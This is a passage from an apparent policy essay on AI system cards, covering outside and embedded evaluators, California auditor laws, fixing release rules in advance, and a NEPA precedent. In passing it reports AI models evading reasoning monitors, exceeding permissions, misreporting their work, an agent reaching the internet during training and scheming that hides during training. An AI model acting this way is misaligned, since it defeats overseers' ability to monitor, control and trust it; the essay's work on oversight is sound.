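| A tester's opinion that the model may have reached a threshold | Legal duty (a confidentiality contract) | Reject | The tester's conclusion in its own words |

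No company will say it withheld a result because it was embarrassing, so the outsider can check whether the company treats good and bad results alike. If it published the same measure in its last card, when the model did well, or publishes it now for other categories, then sensitivity is probably not the real reason for withholding it. The outsider also needs a list of every test the company ran, because a result left out of the draft will not appear in the full text either.

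Checking 100 redactions at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours, which fits into the four days that the release calendar above allows for internal review. If the outsider objects to a redaction, the card should include the objection without revealing the redacted text. This is better than a veto, because one private reviewer should not be able to stop a launch. The waiting period would start only once the outsider had signed.

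A state agency could then check the outside checkers' work by sampling redactions. Suppose 5 of the 100 redactions are improper and an official reads 20 at random. The chance of missing all five is (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 32%, so the official would find at least one about 68% of the time after little more than three hours of reading.

### What an outside tester can vouch for

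A lawyer or accountant with some technical help could check redactions. Testing the model itself takes specialists, who can vouch only for the results of the tests they ran on a particular checkpoint. Those results don't establish that the model is safe or that the company has no worse results on file, though readers may assume they do.

METR's recent work shows how far the conditions vary, even for one evaluator.

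| Engagement | Time and access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, March 2026 | One person onsite for three weeks, attacking part of the monitoring system | METR reported the findings, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026, with Redwood Research | Six days onsite; no ability to query the model involved | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work |
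| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Nonpublic answers from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a detailed questionnaire | METR did not need the companies' approval, but the report does not mark every omission |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |

A tester's statement should give the number of days it had and what it would have done with more. METR and the AI safety research group Redwood originally planned two days at OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to two further visits, which brought the total to six days and let the evaluators clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier drafts. Without the extra days, their conclusions would have rested on poorer data. Even with six days, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

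At OpenAI, the evaluators could not directly reach the relevant infrastructure data, so they depended partly on what the company gave them. They asked how OpenAI had put together its datasets and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Evaluators who test only the final checkpoint also cannot describe how a model changed during training. Signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, can increase during training and then disappear from view if the model stops writing out its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues also cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

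Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

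Paying evaluators from a pool would address the concern about fees, but not the worry Bauer-Kahan reports about regaining access. An evaluator who takes no money from a company still needs its permission to test the next model. Pooled payment would therefore need to come with a right of access, or someone other than the developer would need to choose the evaluator.

Companies need to remove dangerous details, but a general right to approve the text also lets them soften its conclusions. The OpenAI investigation at least describes its access limits and how much its redactions matter, so readers can judge how far to trust it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to admit several groups, each with the same access as the companies' own safety staff.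 A second group helps because a company that pressures one evaluator cannot be sure what the other will publish.

The card's entry on outside testers should therefore be a statement that each tester signs. It should cover the tester's time and access, anything the company refused to provide, who paid, and who could change the text.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some claims in a system card are about the company itself, such as Anthropic's figure for how often Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in internal use. Evaluators who can only query the model cannot check these claims. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with much the same access to systems, staff and internal records as an employee. Other industries have long accepted outside inspectors on site. For instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear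 plant.

METR's two onsite visits were the first such assessments of frontier developers. They were small, and because both companies had agreed to them, they show little about how a reluctant company would behave. But in three weeks one person found several weaknesses that Anthropic's own staff had missed, and Anthropic fixed one of them, a bug that left some agents unmonitored, in less than a day. METR said the mislabelling flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know the company's infrastructure.

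Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time the visits. A developer that chooses the timing may invite evaluators only when it expects good results. A fixed schedule gives the developer time to make things look better before each visit. Visits could also follow a trigger such as a serious incident, but often only people inside the company can see one. Surprise visits are hard to arrange because evaluators need vetting and secure equipment. The paper therefore recommends a continuous presence, with a closer investigation after any serious incident or major change. Until evaluators have the staff for that, they could make periodic visits and return after such events.

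A permanent team may grow too close to the company that hosts it. The paper suggests that colleagues who do not work at the company review the team's findings, and that evaluators rotate or wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. The paper does not recommend barring everyone with past ties to the industry, because too few people have the skills.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as staff doing similar work, and to be given a reason whenever the company refuses a request. The agreement should also protect evaluators from legal action for testing within the agreed scope, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended for outside evaluators. In return, the company would get controls such as requiring evaluators to use company-owned laptops and limiting what they take offsite. The company would still face some legal risk, because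 a court can order the release of an auditor's records, as happened to Capital One with a report on a data breach.

The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months, covering the evidence, the limits of the work and any recommendations the company has not acted on. The company could redact only sensitive information and would publish its own response, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The paper also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would defeat the purpose in the cases that matter most, and the paper's final recommendations leave it out. Serious concerns would go first to a named senior employee and then to the board, and government would be added later.

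Developers made their first promises of this kind in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. He also proposed limits on redaction. Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support without committing their companies to anything. The pledges are voluntary, and "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal unless the agreement defines it.

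Embedded teams would supplement testing of the released model, which Charnock and colleagues leave out because it usually needs only remote access. The teams' quarterly reports would also come too late for many release decisions, since the median leading model is overtaken in well under a quarter. The team should therefore sign a short statement in each card on the claims about internal use. It could also check the redactions, because the paper lists unredacted transparency reports and records of deployment decisions among the documents it might read.

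### California's auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require any company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register starting January 1, 2029.

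AB 1405 also sets rules on auditor independence. An auditor cannot take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it cannot review its own earlier work. It also cannot assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as SB 53 requires developers to keep redacted text. The ban on impairing interests presumably allows ordinary fees, since companies could not otherwise hire auditors, so the pressure to please a paying client remains.

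The law covers audits of compliance, which probably include checking that a transparency report contains what SB 53 requires. It may not cover a virology test or an attempt to break a model's safeguards, because these measure the model and may not relate to any legal duty. Some evaluators whose results appear in system cards may therefore never have to register.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to move faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines of May 1, 2027 for publishing the criteria for verification organizations and December 1, 2027 for the preparatory work under AB 1405. Newsom also asked for advice on two measures directly relevant to system cards: placing verifiers onsite at every large frontier developer, and requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

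California's Government Operations Agency responded in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

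In the EU, a company passes on its outside evaluators' reports as part of its own Model Report. Under the California proposal, the evaluator would report directly to the state, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The state could compare them with the public card and notice a missing result. But this would help before a launch only if the state had both the findings and the developer's full text by then.

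The recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature passes them into law. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that members could introduce bills once they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

CalMatters also quotes Rif Saurous, a METR employee, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This pressure exists even at METR, which is a nonprofit. The agency's report proposes that California license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or technical skill, and suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Licensing might catch auditors who have already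 given in to the pressure. Having the state assign auditors would remove much of the pressure, because a company could not punish a harsh report by hiring someone else next time.

Another proposal, which could work against these, would fund CalCompute, the state's public cloud computing program, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. If companies can choose how much auditing to buy, a surcharge gives them a reason to buy less, so the law would first have to set a minimum scope for audits.

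Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is only for show. O'Shaughnessy's concern is more serious for a broad audit of a company's safety culture, where an auditor needs candid staff, than for a check on redactions. A redaction checker needs only two versions of a document and a list of tests, so minimal cooperation is enough.

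## Making the card count in the release decision

A developer can publish a punctual, complete and independently checked card and still release the model exactly as planned. To have an effect, the card has to influence the people who decide on the release, or someone who can put pressure on them. This can happen in four ways, each with several steps that can fail.

### From the card to the decision

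A system card can affect the release decision before it is published. Staff who find a problem can point out that the result will be public on launch day, and managers may decide to fix the model first. This requires no regulator and no early publication. It fails when managers can leave the result out, so a rule on contents helps here more than a rule on dates. Protection for employees who report a misleading card also helps, and Bommasani and colleagues count whistleblower protections among the key instruments of transparency.

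A published figure can also make a later bad one more damaging to the developer. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If OpenAI had to run the same test on its next model, and that model exceeded its permissions 10% of the time, anyone could compare that figure with Astra's.

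A waiting period gives outsiders time to read the card and report problems to the company, which can then delay or change the release. But the company can ignore these reports, because it doesn't have to reply. A rule could require it to publish an answer to every substantive objection before launch, grouping those that make the same point. The company could still release the model, but its answer would be on record if the objectors turned out to be right.

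A card can affect the release decision if a regulator or a large customer refuses to go ahead without an adequate one. The regulator or customer needs to receive the card early, employ people who understand it, and have the power and the will to refuse. American regulators mostly lack that power. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over pre-deployment approval, on the grounds that this leaves developers room to experiment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through its standard testing process with the federal government before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and that the government had asked for no changes. The officials may have found nothing wrong or may not have felt able to ask for changes.

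A bank or government department could write into its contract that it will not switch to a new model until an adequate card has been public for two weeks. Few companies will want to be the first to do this, because a customer that waits while its competitors switch may lose business. Government departments have less to lose from waiting, so they could go first.

Liability can make a card affect the next release if the card reveals that the company broke a promise in its safety framework, someone with the right to sue does so, and the penalty is large enough to change the company's decision. SB 53 made this possible by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, and The Midas Project has alleged a breach over GPT-5.3-Codex. But many promises are too vague to be clearly broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025)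 scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions from its framework or to determine whether it had kept its commitments.

A lawsuit can also rest on other law. According to Mother Jones, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming it had knowingly released unsafe products. In September he asked the court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. In such a case, a card is evidence of what the company knew on release day. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to want a vaguer card, so a rule that relies on liability also needs a fixed list of contents.

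### Fixing the release rule before the results

A decision statement can bind a company only if the release rule existed before the results. Otherwise the company can look at the results and choose a rule that they satisfy. Suppose a threshold has five reasonable readings, each of which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the readings were independent, a company free to choose among them afterwards would have a 41% chance of finding at least one that clears the model (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 10%.

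A binding statement would work like this:

1. Before it starts testing the final checkpoint, the developer publishes the release rule. This gives each threshold, the test and score that decide it, and what the company will do in each case. If a test has to stay secret, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the full text and shows the text to its outside checker.
2. In the card, the developer copies out the rule and puts a result and a finding next to each condition.
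3. If the developer has changed the rule since testing began, the card gives the date, the old and new wording, the reason, and the finding under each wording.
4. The old wording decides the current release. The new wording applies from the next model.
5. If the company wants to release a model against its own rule, a named executive signs a statement of the reasons.

The invented developer's model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, against a threshold of 50%. After seeing this result, the developer's managers decide to count only break-ins completed within four hours, reasoning that real defenders would notice a longer attack. One of the three successes was that quick.

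| | Rule published on May 3 | Rule as changed on June 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Succeeds in at least 50% of attempts | Succeeds within four hours in at least 50% of attempts |
| Result | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 95% confidence interval (exact method) | 7% to 65% | Less than 1% to 45% |
| Finding | Cannot rule out | Not reached |
| Consequence | Release only with the stronger safeguards | Release with ordinary safeguards |

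The managers may be right about defenders. But they thought of the change only after a result that would have required stronger safeguards, and a reader who saw only the June column would not know that. Under the procedure above, the May rule applies to this release, and the company can use the June rule for its next model if that rule still seems sensible.

Companies will object that the old rule may be wrong and could delay a harmless model for weeks. The signed exception in step 5 lets them proceed if they publicly explain why. An executive who has to sign the decision will probably want to understand it first.

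These measures do not help if the release rule requires nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that their frameworks often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median, so better commitments are possible.

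### Rereading a threshold in the card itself

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed how it read the CB-2 threshold while reporting whether the model had reached it. Under its policy at the time, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many earlier models already did this, because they make such teams more productive. It said it had meant a much larger step, like the one continuous access to a world-leading expert would provide. Mythos Preview fell short on that reading, and Anthropic wrote that it would probably revise the policy to match.

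The new reading makes sense, since a threshold that many existing models have already passed cannot guide decisions about new ones. Anthropic was also open about the problem and had evidence for its finding. In a trial where people with biology PhDs used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, every plan had critical shortcomings. Anthropic also did not release the model to the general public. Even so, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have narrowed the threshold if the results had not forced it to address the question. By September, in its card for Mythos 5.1, the company described CB-2 in terms of replacing rare experts, which is close to the April reading.

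The rest of the policy was also new. According to Anthropic's policy page, version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day the company made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff, and a smaller update followed in April. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the policy to suit the model, and at least one change broadened a threshold. Anthropic says in the card that it replaced an older autonomy threshold with one that it believes would cover several of its past models. But a company that revises its rules while testing its most capable model should date each change and show what the finding would have been without it.

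A less obvious case in the same card involves a set of automated research tasks that Anthropic used to give its models. A model that failed them was probably too weak to speed up AI research dramatically. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, did too well for the tasks to rule out that ability. Anthropic still published the scores but did not use them in its determination. It relied mainly on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

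Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked with respondents to clarify their answers, as they had for its previous model, but it did not do so this time. Low scores on the research tasks would have helped clear the model, but it scored high, so Anthropic looked for other evidence. This is a reasonable use of such tests, but the finding then depends on which other evidence the developer chooses. A rule should therefore require developers to state in advance what will replace a test once models do too well on it, and how many worrying survey answers would change the finding.

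### Why two companies held models back

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without a general release. Anthropic held it back mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, which would help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, but Zvi points out that OpenAI did so as a general precaution, while Anthropic was responding to a specific danger.

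In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even with a general release. Some online commentators thought the footnote showed that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model, while others drew the opposite conclusion. A kinder reading is that the policy deals with catastrophes, and the company judged the lesser harm of a wave of computer break-ins separately. Either way, a reader who knew only the published rules could not have predicted the decision.

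Disclosure does not seem to have caused the decision. Staff had been using an early version of the model for 42 days when the card came out, and the card explained a choice Anthropic had already made. The card gives the evidence and reasons for that choice but no release rule, because none existed for this danger. Anthropic also said the findings would inform how it released later models and designed their safeguards, which gives the card a purpose that does not depend on the current release.

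OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but held it back in September because internal tests showed that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within permission and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

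The public learned this from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on September 28. OpenAI confirmed it through statements from Jain, but doesn't appear to have published a system card for GPT-6.1 afterward. It probably had the figures for one, because its card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of whether the model misleads users about its coding work or about a broken search tool, and the company said GPT-6.1 was less honest than Astra.

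The prospect of publishing a card may have influenced OpenAI's decision. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 in October, it would have had to publish worse results on honesty and permission a few weeks after calling GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. But Jain did not mention this, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had just apologized after its agents broke into Australian government websites, and it had paused much of the work on its most capable models after an agent in training got onto the internet. That agent was not GPT-6.1, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but a new model that exceeded its permissions would have been hard to defend that month. It is unclear from the evidence how much each of these motives mattered.

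Neither model appears to have crossed a published threshold. Anthropic said so directly, and Jain's reasons concerned honesty and permission, which are outside the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks. She said OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, but outsiders don't know what that bar is. A published threshold did affect the timing of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed that release to add safety tests once it thought the model might reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

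It is hard to hold a company to the same release standard twice if the standard was never published. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only a little worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a level of this fault that it had refused in September. Readers cannot tell which from a comparison with GPT-6 Astra alone.

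When a company drops a release because of its own test results, the rule should also require its next card to report the dropped model's scores on those tests next to the new model's. A company that has held back a model under an unwritten standard should have to write the standard down before its next release. Companies may say that reporting the scores punishes caution by making them publish bad results for a model nobody can buy. But OpenAI had already described the faults to reporters, and adding the scores two months later would have done it little harm.

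### A precedent in environmental law

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a dam or a highway. The statement has to cover the action's foreseeable effects and the alternatives to it.

Regulations from 1978 added a timetable. The agency published a draft statement, took comments, and answered them in a final version. It generally could not decide until at least 90 days after notice of the draft and 30 days after notice of the final statement. Until then, it could not take steps that would harm the environment or rule out alternatives. After deciding, it had to publish a record that set out the alternatives, the factors it had weighed, and whether it had adopted every practicable way of reducing the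 harm.

NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort, the Supreme Court held that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency can report that a project will do serious damage and then approve it.

The act has no enforcement section, so opponents have largely enforced it by suing under the general law on agency decisions. In the *Calvert Cliffs* case of 1971, about a nuclear power plant, a federal appeals court held that judges could enforce the procedure strictly. A judge who finds a statement inadequate can send the decision back to the agency. This can stop the project until the agency redoes the work, a delay that agencies and developers have feared more than any fine.

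Much of this system has weakened since 2023, when Congress limited most statements to 150 pages and two years of work. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations in 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The act still requires a statement, but the waiting periods were only in the regulations. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some no longer require a public draft. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court called the act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement should cover. An appeals court had found the statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah incomplete, although it was more than 3,600 pages long.

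The drawbacks are well documented. The council found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, and that final statements in a similar period averaged 661 pages. In *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, counted 387 NEPA cases in the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the average case ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review.

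The benefits are harder to count, because a project that an agency improves or drops early leaves little evidence. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. He found that environmental impact statements gave the agencies' environmental staff more influence, and that this influence depended on outside critics who could understand the analysis and take the agency to court. The staff could tell their managers that a weak analysis would lose in court, and the managers had reason to believe them.

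Agencies prepare a full statement for fewer than 1% of the actions they review, and short assessments or exemptions cover the rest. Some agencies add protections to a project so that its effects fall below the level that requires a full statement. This can make the project less harmful, though critics regard it as evasion. The option of a short card could similarly lead developers to strengthen their safeguards in order to qualify.

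NEPA applies to the government's own decisions, which citizens can already challenge in court, whereas system card rules apply to private AI developers, and SB 53 lets only California's attorney general sue for its penalties. Courts would also be far too slow to stop a release, since a lawsuit of 4.2 years lasts about 31 times as long as the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in front. It would work better to bar a developer automatically from launching a model until its card has been public for the required period. NEPA's waiting periods disappeared when the executive branch withdrew a set of regulations, so lawmakers who want a waiting period for AI models to last should put it in the statute itself.

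### How much disclosure can restrain

Sceptics can point out that, under SB 53, developers choose their own tests, run most of them and write up the results. Outside testers help, but they depend on the company for access. A company that does not want to find a problem can usually avoid finding one, and even an honest company will tend to look hardest for dangers it already expects. Stelling and colleagues scored most companies close to zero on their commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

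Few readers can act on a system card's results. An ordinary customer who learns that a model can evade monitoring can only switch to another model, whose card may be less candid. Regulators can respond, but most in the United States cannot stop a launch. Reason Foundation likes SB 53's approach but fears that the reports the law requires may become a formality, with companies filing data that meets the requirements without improving anyone's understanding. Under NEPA, paperwork has grown for decades while agencies have remained free to ignore it.

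The two cases of restraint are also some evidence against a duty to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI held their models back on internal evidence, without first publishing a card. A sceptic can conclude that careful companies don't need the duty and that careless ones will satisfy it with a vague page.

Publicity can also push companies towards saying less. A developer that reports twenty faults gives journalists twenty possible stories, whereas OpenAI faced some days of criticism for publishing no card for GPT-4.1. In September, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its November launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, put safety and alignment sixth of seven headings, just before pricing. The new models were no better than their predecessor on most alignment tests, which may explain the change in emphasis, though OpenAI may simply have had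 more to say about office work.

Sometimes companies instead benefit from the publicity that alarming claims attract. In its coverage of Mythos Preview, Gizmodo repeated a common complaint that AI companies talk up a model's dangers to show how powerful it is, and its writer treated an earlier leak about the model as an advertisement. Reporting a specific software flaw partly answers this complaint, because other people can check it. The complaint is harder to dismiss when a company says only that its model is frighteningly capable.

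The best evidence for the sceptics comes from two consecutive OpenAI system cards. In September, OpenAI disclosed that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to try. It said it took the trend seriously and was investigating. Ten weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it reported was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI was honest about the problem both times and released both models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, saw no sign of a plan to fix it.

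The main defence of disclosure is that a card published too late to affect one release can still affect the next. Only 75 days separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI had planned another release in between. Published results give outsiders a baseline, so they can look up what a company means when it later calls a model "less honest" or "more aligned". Publication also lets other researchers find weaknesses in a test before the company relies on it again.

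Google's record offers some support for this. After critics attacked the thin first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google added the missing results within weeks, and by September 2026 it was publishing a 217-page report for Gemini 4 Argon. New laws and the EU code also pushed Google to publish more, so criticism wasn't the only cause. But without that first card, critics would have had less to criticize, and lawmakers would have had a weaker case for requiring more.

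The monitoring example limits this defence. Repeated disclosure made a worsening trend visible but did not lead to a better model or a delay, because no rule set how bad the result had to be before OpenAI would act. If OpenAI had published a limit in September, such as the highest rate of monitor evasion it would accept in a released model, people could have used its November card to check whether GPT-6.2 was within the limit and held the company to it.

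Learning from one release to the next also assumes that the company can recover from a mistake. It can't once people have downloaded the model, as they could with Llama 4. The case for a full waiting period is strongest for these releases, because a card published on launch day comes too late to prevent the harm it describes.

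## Detecting and penalising late or missing cards

Four of the five late or disputed cards listed earlier came out before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have fined anyone for them under that law. Since January 2026, the state can fine a large developer for a late card, but only if someone notices the delay, can prove the dates and persuades an official to act.

### How outsiders notice

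Developers document their releases well because they want customers to know about them. Announcements, app release notes and API model lists are usually dated, and some model names include a date. Google's API name for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro ended in "03-25", the day it was released.

The developer can change the date printed on a card, so that date is weaker evidence than a copy in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores web pages with timestamps the developer does not control. The Archive visits pages irregularly, so a monitor should ask it to save the card's page on launch day. Saving the developer's list of cards that day is also the best way to prove that a card was missing, since the copy will show that the new model was not on the list.

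Companies answer journalists when they might not answer a watchdog group. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google called the model "experimental". Campaigners tend to follow a case after press coverage ends. PauseAI, for example, kept a dated log of Google's releases, edits and replies to reporters over three months.

None of these people can see that a company skipped a test or left out a bad result, but its employees can. Under SB 53, developers may not stop covered employees from reporting the company if they reasonably believe it has broken the law, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Outside researchers find some problems too. Reuters reports in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases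 only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Monitoring a company can be burdensome for a small group. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which helped draft SB 53. OpenAI sought information about Encode's funders and any contact with Elon Musk, whom it was fighting in court. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were about preserving evidence for the Musk case. Whichever account is right, a watchdog should assume that a company's lawyers may read its files.

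### A monitoring routine

The routine below checks whether a card came out on time. Grading its contents is a separate job, which takes the afternoon described earlier.

| When | What the monitor does | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | Writes down the wording of the law or promise, what triggers it and when the card is due | Dated copies of the law or pledge and of the company's framework |
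| Launch day | Records who got access and when | The announcement, the model's name on the programming interface, a screenshot of a working answer |
| Launch day | Looks for the card in the announcement, on the model's page and in the company's list of cards | Archived copies of all three, whether or not the card is there |
| Launch day | Asks the company in writing whether the release needs a card and when it will appear | The question, the reply and the time of each |
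| Daily for 30 days, then weekly | Looks again for the card and for changes to the framework | An archived copy and digital fingerprint of each version |
| When the card appears | Calculates the publication lag and lists any missing items | The calculation and the list |
| Before publishing | Sends the finding to the company, then to the regulator if a law applies | The draft, the company's comments and the complaint |

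The launch-day work should take about an hour, and a simple program can do the daily checks. The log should use one time zone throughout, because a model released at 10 p.m. on March 5 in San Francisco comes out on March 6 in London. The monitor asks the company about a missing card before accusing it, because the company may have put the card at an unexpected address.

A written question to a company about a late or missing card is useful even if the company doesn't answer. If it does, its explanation, such as "not a frontier model", is on record and outsiders can compare it with the company's advertising.

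### Sixty lawmakers and Google DeepMind

In late August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published the model's first card 22 days after the public got access. According to Nolan, the lawmakers called this a "failure to honour" the company's promise and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AISI had taken part.

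Their case was stronger on outside testers than on the date. Under the Seoul text, companies have no deadline for reports on individual models, but they are expected to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk, if they do. PauseAI drew the same distinction in its log, writing that Google had violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment but had "explicitly" violated its promise on outside involvement.

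The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment clearly and to publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release. They also asked it to name all the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing, with the dates of their work.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that AISI and other outsiders test the company's models, including Gemini 2.5.

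Google conceded nothing about timing, but it did name AISI. According to PauseAI's log, the company had declined on April 9 to answer Fortune's questions about AISI's role. It took 142 days, a protest and a letter from 60 legislators to get this one fact, which would have fit on a line of the first card. The letter had no legal force, and Google's reply did not address the request for a timeline.

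### GPT-5.3-Codex

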